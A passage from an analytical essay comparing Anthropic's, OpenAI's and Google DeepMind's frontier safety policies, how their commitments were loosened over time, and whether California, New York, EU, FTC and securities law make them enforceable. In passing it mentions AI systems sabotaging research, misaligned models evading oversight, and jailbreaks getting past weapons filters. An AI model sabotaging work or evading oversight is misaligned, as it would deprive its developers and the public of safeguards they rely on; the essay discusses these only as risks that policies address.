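| Keeping protections against known biological and chemical weapons at least as robust over time | Demand in its wording, but weaker in effect | A footnote describes the plan as an overview of other commitments, which let Anthropic change a safeguard if it reports the change |
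| Delaying a highly capable model while Anthropic leads | Conditional demand | Anthropic judges whether it leads, and whether its argument for safety is strong |
| Matching a rival's better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Request | Anthropic owes a "significant effort" and doesn't have to delay |
| Pausing in other situations | Allowance | Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |

The only unconditional requirement here is to publish something. The clause on known weapons comes closest to guaranteeing a safeguard. A critic could fairly hold Anthropic to the clause's plain wording, but the company could cite the footnote in response.

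OpenAI's main halting clauses would fall in the same row as Anthropic's duty to delay while it leads, since both depend on the company's own findings. Anthropic has to conclude that a model is highly capable and also reach a confident view of its competitors before its duty applies, whereas OpenAI only has to conclude that a model is Critical.

### One dangerous model under three policies

Suppose a model can replace a world-leading specialist in designing biological weapons. With its help, a team with a few million dollars and several recent PhD graduates could develop a new pathogen as harmful as COVID-19. The model can't automate AI research. Its filters are as good as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, but testers find that a well-funded team can get past them in two weeks. Its security would stop ordinary criminals but not a determined government.

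If OpenAI had trained this model, the company would probably rate it Critical, because the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's framework has no standard for biological safeguards at the Critical level, so the company would have to stop further development until it wrote one. It could then resume only with safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk. Filters that fail within two weeks would be hard to defend as sufficient, and OpenAI couldn't release the model with them either.

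OpenAI could still get around this. The Safety Advisory Group could find that the evidence supported only a High rating, which would let training continue. Leadership could reject the group's advice or accept the risk. In each case, though, someone would have to decide against the obvious reading of the text, and the board could reverse that decision.

Google DeepMind would first have to decide whether the model had reached its threshold, which concerns people with "low to medium" resources. The framework doesn't make clear whether a team with a few million dollars fits that description. If the model had reached the threshold, Google DeepMind could release it only if it found the remaining risk acceptable, and the framework would recommend security at level 2+. The company could probably continue training the model.

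Under Anthropic's policy, the model would cross the threshold for novel weapons. The company would follow its plan for such models if it extended these filters to a wider range of uses and kept its other ASL-3 protections, even though a well-funded team could defeat these safeguards. It would fall short of its own recommendation to the industry that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past safeguards reliably, but it has not promised to meet it.

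Because the model doesn't automate research, it isn't highly capable in the policy's sense, and the duties to delay don't apply. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve its release, though they might well decide to hold it back. If they considered the model significantly more capable than those Anthropic had already analysed in public, the company would have to publish a risk analysis on release. The next Risk Report to cover the model would have to discuss whether the model had crossed the threshold, whether its safeguards met the industry recommendation, and why Anthropic thought the benefits justified the danger. Anthropic would not have to get an outside review.

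Changing the facts changes the duties:

| Change to the example | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards | May lower its requirements if it meets all the conditions | May count the rival's release when it judges the remaining risk | Board and trust must approve the Risk Report if the comparison plays a major role |
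| The company never releases the model | Must still halt development | No clear duty to stop | No Risk Report has to cover the model |
| The model also automates AI research, and the company is clearly ahead | Must halt development | No clear duty to stop | Must delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or loses its lead |
| The model also automates AI research, and a careless rival is close behind | Must halt, unless the rival's conduct justifies an adjustment | No clear duty to stop | No duty to delay |

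Anthropic's reporting rules, like its halting clauses, have a gap for unreleased models. Risk Reports must cover internal models only if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and the 30-day deadline for a separate analysis has the same limit. Anthropic could therefore keep a model internal without any public report if it could help design a pandemic weapon but raised neither concern. A government could still steal that model, or an employee misuse it. OpenAI's much shorter clause covers this case because it applies during development, whatever the company plans to do with the model.

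## Have Anthropic's precise commitments held when they came due?

Anthropic has kept some of its precise commitments and loosened or dropped others. It put in place the ASL-3 safeguards that its early policy had described in detail. But it relaxed its testing rules after failing to meet some of them, and it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied it. In February 2026, it gave up its promise to pause.

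An exact promise can be useful even if the company breaks or abandons it, because outsiders can tell that it did. If Anthropic changes a testing interval from three months to six, anyone who compares the two texts can see that it weakened the commitment. A company that had promised only "regular" tests could start testing half as often without contradicting its policy.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained in "Rules Versus Standards" (1992) why exactness isn't always worth the trouble. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation recurs often. Dangerous new AI abilities appear rarely and look different each time, which on this reasoning favours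 standards. But Anthropic applies its own standards, with no judge to do it, so when it replaces a rule with a standard, it also gains discretion.

### The first year of testing

The original policy of September 2023 required Anthropic to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. Anthropic also had to leave a sixfold safety buffer below the dangerous level.

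If a model would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, Anthropic could scale it up fourfold before the next test, and it would still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) short of that level.

Anthropic replaced these rules with version 2.0 in October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the old text:

| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | What version 2.0 required instead |
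| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing every three months | It finished its latest tests three days late | Testing after six months of accumulated improvements |
| Tasks for measuring autonomy | It replaced the tasks named in the policy without amending the policy | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold, with no tests fixed in advance |
| Drawing out a model's abilities | Some tests omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step | Effort to match what likely attackers would make, in place of a rule about using 1% of compute |
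| Sixfold buffer | It hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer | Informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results |

Because the rule was exact, the three-day delay was clearly a breach, though a trivial one that the public learned about from Anthropic itself. The company's explanation also supports Kaplow's argument. Anthropic found that the three-month interval led its teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. It also found that nobody could yet predict a buffer with confidence, which meant it couldn't follow a rule that required such a prediction.

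Still, Anthropic made its requirements looser or more general in all four areas. The two lessons it drew were that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better.

The new testing interval was also less exact than it looked. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a blog post from the day of the change, points out that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. If Anthropic checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, it could start a full assessment six weeks late without breaking the policy.

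Even the original threshold for autonomy, passing at least half of a set of tasks, caused a dispute. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic treated its five sample tasks as a "yellow line", an early warning that should come before the real threshold. Stein-Perlman accused the company of misdescribing its own threshold, but withdrew the accusation after another reader concluded from the policy that the threshold referred to the whole class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and that the five were only a sample.

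That reader still thought the five tasks gave poor early warning. If a model can pass exactly half of all such tasks, and its results on different tasks are independent, it has a 50% chance of passing two or fewer out of five. Anthropic could therefore have seen a low score from a model that had already reached the threshold.

Anthropic's list of shortfalls may also have been incomplete. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic had promised in the original policy to publish a list of security measures once RAND released its report on protecting model weights. The report came out in late May 2024, but Anthropic published no such list that summer. It did publish its planned ASL-3 security controls alongside version 2.0, but labelled them non-binding.

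SaferAI judged version 2.0 weaker and vaguer than the original. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post agreed with SaferAI that the text was vaguer, that the threshold for automated research was much higher and that the standard for deployment safeguards was weaker. The commenter disagreed about security, finding both versions quite vague, and mostly disagreed about biological weapons.

Stein-Perlman first objected that the new security standard described themes and left out specific measures. He then accepted some of this vagueness, because nobody knew in advance which measures would be best, and a company committed to the wrong ones would waste resources. He added that strong versions of such broad commitments need outside auditors, who would do the job of Kaplow's judge.

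His other objection is harder to answer. He wanted the policy to pass the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks. A policy passes if it would be good enough even for a company whose leaders don't share Anthropic's worries. A list of required measures would constrain such a company more than a duty to make a convincing argument, because its leaders would be easy to convince.

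### Changes made just before a deadline

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time in May 2025. It had changed two related commitments in the previous two months.

Version 2.1, on 31 March, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it no longer had to have ASL-4 tests ready when it reached ASL-3. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new version also added a weapons threshold above ASL-3 and split the automated research threshold in two, which provided some of the detail that the old promise was supposed to produce.

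However, people had relied on that promise. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had cited it to a critic as proof that the policy would bind the company beyond ASL-3. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first of two newsletter posts on the later rewrite.

On 14 May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders excluded from the attackers it had to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders"; now it also excluded sophisticated insiders who weren't working for a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses didn't call for protection against either group. For biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on every question than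 through theft by one of the few employees capable of stealing the model. For automated research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI system itself.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalls that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. Some people thought ASL-3 meant stopping even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He doesn't claim that this disagreement prompted version 2.2. But if Anthropic had kept the stricter reading, it might have had to delay ASL-3 or admit that it had fallen short. The timing of the change may therefore have been convenient, even if the argument about threats is correct.

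The automated research threshold changed at a similar moment. Until February 2026, a model reached one of its levels, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misalignment and explaining how it had reduced them.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling this out now depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, keeping a precise promise it had made at the previous model's launch to write one for every clearly more capable model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and the duty attached to it. Anthropic had already done similar work voluntarily, so the change didn't obviously save it any effort on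 Opus 4.6, but the next model could now reach the old threshold without triggering any duty.

Anthropic kept the higher level, which was about doubling the speed of AI progress, but repeatedly reworded it. In version 2.0, Anthropic estimated that effective compute normally grew 4.2-fold a year from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training, or about 35-fold in total. Doubling that speed would fit two years of growth into one, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

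That figure was harder to check than it looked. As Stein-Perlman noted, a developer can't observe effective compute directly and must infer it from noisy benchmark results. A developer that waited until it saw a 1,000-fold increase over the past year would also be late, because progress would be even faster by then.

The current wording drops the historical figure. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that the threshold means doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. It described that version's changes as mostly clarifications but conceded that some were substantive. In version 3.4, it ruled out cases where AI tools only keep progress steady. Both revisions excluded a reading under which a model would have reached the threshold sooner.

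### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

The promise to pause was firm but only partly specified. Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, so nobody could tell exactly what would trigger a pause beyond ASL-3.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping it in version 3.0. The first was uncertainty about whether models had crossed its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more capable models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals, but the evidence was so unclear that it persuaded few people.

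The second was that governments had moved slowly. The third was that a single company might find the safeguards for higher levels impossible to build. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that its top security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". This is weaker support than it seems, because Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level below SL5. Karnofsky makes the stronger claim that Anthropic had no plausible way to resist state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing or slowing down almost as much.

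Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by writing easy definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy and openly dropped the promise, which was more honest.

Karnofsky also argues more generally against rigid commitments, which he calls a "double-edged sword". They make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it predicted badly. When the prediction was bad, he argues, safety staff spend their time on compliance, colleagues satisfy the letter of a rule they think is silly, and people come to resent safety work in general.

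His evidence comes from inside the company. He thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the Constitutional Classifiers largely because of the policy, and many departments had to cooperate to run them in products, handle customers' complaints and decide who should get exemptions. Even so, he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

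He considers the effect on security more mixed. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements. ASL-4 worked worst of all, because its goals were so daunting that the urgency of the ASL-3 effort disappeared.

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal motivates people best if it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner runs faster chasing a personal record than chasing the world record. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly backed a goal, and much less because of the threat of a pause. That is hard to verify, because the ASL-3 commitments came with both public backing and a threatened pause, and their success doesn't show which mattered more.

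He concedes that the freedom to do the right thing also allows doing nothing, and that version 3.0 doesn't force Anthropic to write good Risk Reports or set good goals. He relies on outsiders to compare what different companies publish.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky thinks critics treated a first draft as if it should never change. The policy always allowed for revision, and he never saw a voluntary pause as one of its core goals. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself.

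Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argues that employees benefited from this impression because it made working at Anthropic more acceptable to people worried about AI.

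After version 3.0 was released, Hubinger defended his earlier comments by saying he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines wouldn't move. The distinction is real, but by drawing it he concedes that clear wording did not guarantee lasting commitment. Mowshowitz finds this defense hard to reconcile with a plain reading of what Hubinger wrote.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, given the company's goals. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. But both think a company should face consequences for making a promise it wouldn't keep, even if breaking it is the best remaining option, because otherwise people have little reason to trust its next promise. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz describes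 flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise to pause and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used its exception for competition, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. Losing the promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

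But they also fear that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its new reports. They list firm commitments that Anthropic could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability, but Version 3.4 includes neither.

The old promise did make the retreat conspicuous. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* called the change a "dramatic shift", and Mowshowitz found that almost all mainstream coverage presented it as walking back a core promise. Anthropic went ahead despite the criticism and loss of trust.

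Smaller changes in the same rewrite were easier to miss. Anthropic's updates page has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two biggest rewrites. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement, which *Silent Revision* found didn't cover every dropped commitment. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had also removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, without explaining why in the policy.

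Anthropic has since recorded its changes more fully. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including both revised thresholds. Some recent changes have also tightened the policy. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to say so whenever it redacts part of a public Risk Report. But the same version guarantees access to the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance were guaranteed it.

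### Exact goals without an obligation

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, with its dated but non-binding goals, separates precision from obligation more cleanly than anything else Anthropic has published. By late November 2026, Anthropic had reported the following on the goals it had given dates that spring:

| Goal | Target date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First phase of two experimental security projects | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", according to an entry of 19 October |
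| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an entry of 8 July |
| Keeping training in line with Claude's Constitution, the document describing how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Outperforming its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigating attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
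| Recording and analysing all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| A strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

Anthropic did best on its jailbreak goal. It built an automated system and compared it with human bounty hunters at jailbreaking three generations of its filters, using eight questions for each. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

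Even here, the comparison used only Anthropic's biological weapons filters, while the goal as originally worded also covered filters for chemical weapons. Anthropic has promised a more detailed post on the results.

Because the deadlines for its security projects were flexible, Anthropic could postpone the first phase by four and a half months to work on ordinary security, the neglected area Karnofsky had worried about. It then built a prototype of an extremely secure working environment, but did little work on physical security to match. For the other project, it developed a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Outsiders can't tell whether a binding deadline in May would have forced Anthropic to put its effort in the wrong place or led it to finish a project.

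Anthropic did less well on the Constitution goal. In May, it had planned to set up a systematic oversight process for its training data, and to assess its models' behaviour using methods validated on intentionally misaligned models. It carried out the behavioural assessments, but tested its methods on misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It ran the data check on a sample, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely.

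Anthropic had also promised to publish changes to the Constitution within 90 days of updating it internally. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which can be much later. After retiring its alignment goal, Anthropic kept the publication promise but did not set a new alignment goal. It still lists alignment audits among the measures it expects to have in place when AI can automate research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

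The Roadmap's wording is specific enough that a reader can compare the May goal with the October entry and see which parts Anthropic completed. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model when it misses a goal.

The completion rate also can't show that the goals were demanding. Anthropic chose its old safeguards by asking what would make the risk low. For the Roadmap goals, according to Karnofsky, the team asked who would need to be involved and whether those people thought the work was doable. A company that sets goals this way should meet most of them, whether or not the risk falls.

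### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped

Anthropic's rivals have also abandoned exact commitments. OpenAI's 2023 beta called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and it tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. Version 2 dropped both. Google DeepMind made some of its wording vaguer and less firm when it moved from version 2.0 to 3.0, and SaferAI marked the company down for the move.

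Anthropic's revisions are easier to list because it made more exact promises and kept a log of the changes, so counting abandoned commitments would penalize it for being easier to check. It is better to compare how important the abandoned commitments were, and Anthropic does worse on that measure. It gave up its general promise to pause, while OpenAI dropped a testing interval and a category of risk, but both versions of OpenAI's framework limit further development of the most dangerous models.

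## Does the law make the detail enforceable?

The law makes some of the detail enforceable. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but each developer chooses which document counts as its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents for this purpose, so following much of the exact wording in their main policies is still voluntary.

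### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it passed (Anthropic, 2025).

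SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists the subjects a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally, but the company decides what to promise on each. The law also requires transparency reports on new models, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers, as Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* explains.

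A company that doesn't comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group that spots a violation can't take the company to court under this law.

The penalty is tiny for companies of this size. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone is no reason to delay a profitable model, although fines for several violations would add up, and an official finding would embarrass a company that markets itself on safety.

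Companies can also change their frameworks without permission. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. (Anthropic's own rule for the RSP allows no such delay.) A company that expects trouble meeting a commitment can therefore amend it first, without violating it.

SB 53's rules on false statements apply beyond the framework itself. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, or about catastrophic risks from its models and how it manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report to be running filters that it had knowingly switched off, it could be liable, even though SB 53 doesn't require Risk Reports. This rule wouldn't apply if Anthropic disclosed that it had switched them off.

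### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban when they brought the text closer to California's.

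The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers was due to start on 2 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the accompanying Code of Practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, gives developers sample wording and placeholders to fill in.

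The Code prescribes more of a framework's content than SB 53 does. It calls for measurable risk tiers and estimates of when a company's models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. Signatories also agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. This commitment is broader than the duties to delay that remain in Anthropic's RSP. Each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable", but the EU's AI Office can challenge its reasoning.

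EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue for the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine for 2026 about $138 million. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, so its maximum fine for 2027 will be at least about $1 billion.

Under the Code, however, the AI Office receives the full framework, while the public may get only a summary. Outsiders may therefore never read the most detailed enforceable text.

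### The documents the companies chose

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. This made it the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic kept the RSP as a voluntary policy, though it notes in the current version that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements".

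The compliance framework covers more dangers than the RSP. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation among the framework's subjects, and the RSP has no threshold for any of these. Both documents cover chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. But the list doesn't include automated AI research, the only ability that can trigger a duty to delay under the RSP.

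This autumn, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". His criticism was part of a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces. SB 53 does require a framework to address internal use, but a company can do that by describing its practices without promising to limit anything.

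Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by defending the compliance framework and the changes in version 3 of the RSP as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary. He also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Flexibility is a fair reason not to turn every safety practice into a legal duty, but it doesn't answer Calvin's complaint. The Attorney General can enforce very little in a document that leaves internal use to the company's discretion.

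When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months later, it openly dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this, because the promise was part of the voluntary policy.

OpenAI made the same kind of split on 28 May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It keeps many of the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, in some cases almost word for word, but few of the consequences:

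| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3, with nearly the same wording |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3, with similar wording |
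| Manipulation | Excluded | Included, but without any tiers |
| Loss of control | Research categories only | Three tiers, mostly labelled exploratory |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical thresholds, the latter with a measure of speed | Part of loss of control, with no measure of speed |
| Halting development | Required for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No explicit rule |
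| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use of a model rated High for cyberattacks | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that evade oversight |
| Rivals' conduct | OpenAI may lower its requirements under four conditions | No such clause |

The new framework is stricter in a few places. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, includes tiers for loss of control, and has no explicit clause letting OpenAI relax its safeguards because a rival has relaxed its own. But if a model became dangerous during development, OpenAI's duties would be much less clear than under the Preparedness Framework. The new framework lets OpenAI approve continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could argue that development must stop when the risk isn't acceptable, but OpenAI states this only for deployment.

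The document also lets OpenAI decide how much outside scrutiny it gets. OpenAI "may solicit" expert advice, and the document's list of security measures is explicitly incomplete. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who approves deployments. A lawyer might argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework, but that would be harder to argue for the rest of the policy.

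SB 53 also applies to Google, and its effect depends largely on which document Google uses to comply. If Google uses the FSF, its actual safety policy becomes enforceable, though the Attorney General would have to prove violations of terms such as "acceptable" and "appropriate". If Google uses a separate document, any commitment left out of that document stays voluntary, as at Anthropic and OpenAI.

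### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cyberattacks. The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at that level. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them and so had broken both its framework and the law.

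OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, Fortune reported that month. OpenAI interprets it as requiring these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, and it said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Calvin, who read the same documents, didn't find them ambiguous.

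OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a misaligned model with hacking skills is less dangerous if it loses track of its plans after an hour. But the cyberattack row in OpenAI's table doesn't list autonomy as a condition. OpenAI could easily have added it before the release and still hasn't done so.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or public finding seems to have followed. That doesn't clear OpenAI, but it leaves the company's interpretation unchallenged by anyone with the power to overrule it.

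A court wouldn't have to accept OpenAI's interpretation just because OpenAI wrote the text. But the Attorney General would have to argue over what "large-scale" means and whether autonomy matters, then obtain internal records of how staff used the model, for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Even if a court found that OpenAI had broken its framework, the company's claim to have complied might fall under the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

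The dispute is also evidence that detail helps, because the Midas Project could point to a particular safeguard and release. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" protections for internal use, the Midas Project would have had almost nothing to allege.

The same complaint would be harder to make today, because the rule at issue doesn't appear in the Frontier Governance Framework. A critic would have to argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts as part of OpenAI's legal framework, or that OpenAI had misled the public about following it.

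### Broken promises as deception

Laws against deceptive business practices could apply directly to the voluntary policies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC said it generally won't pursue "puffing", or praise so vague that ordinary customers don't take it seriously.

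Exact claims are easier to challenge. An investigator could test whether Anthropic has followed its plan to keep its biological weapons filters at least as robust as its first ones, but no test could disprove a company's claim that it cares deeply about safety.

The FTC could treat broken promises in a safety framework as deception without any new AI statute, and privacy law offers an encouraging precedent. In the 1990s, few American companies had a general legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but many published one anyway, and the FTC began treating broken privacy promises as deception. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in "The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy" (2014) that the resulting settlements came to work much like a body of case law.

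The FTC would have to show that a claim in the safety policy mattered to customers. That would be harder than with a privacy policy, which tells customers what will happen to their own data, because few people choose a chatbot for its publisher's rules on pandemic weapons. Large businesses that check their suppliers' safety policies might be the best evidence.

The other difficulty is that a company can change a plan without having lied about it. To prove deception, the FTC would usually need to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic's public announcements of its changes help protect it from such a claim. So do the qualifications in the RSP, such as the warning that "specifics may change" beside its plan for known weapons.

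### What Anthropic's investors can challenge

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Outside shareholders have little say in how the company is run, because the founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. But outside shareholders can sue if Anthropic misled them.

The rules are strictest for the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares. Investors who bought shares in the offering can recover losses from a material misstatement in it without proving that Anthropic intended to deceive them. For other public statements, such as Risk Reports, they would generally have to prove that the company knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

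Risk warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic disclosed that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. An investor who bought shares after those warnings would struggle to claim that Anthropic had promised safety.

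In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The State of AI, a commentary site, had predicted that Anthropic would give opponents a legal document to quote if it described the danger as bluntly as its own staff do, but that understating the danger would also be risky.

On the day of the listing, Amodei made a much broader promise than any in the RSP. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying that Anthropic will pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The promise has no exception for careless rivals. But it depends on Anthropic's own confidence, so an investor would need evidence that the company had gone ahead without that confidence.

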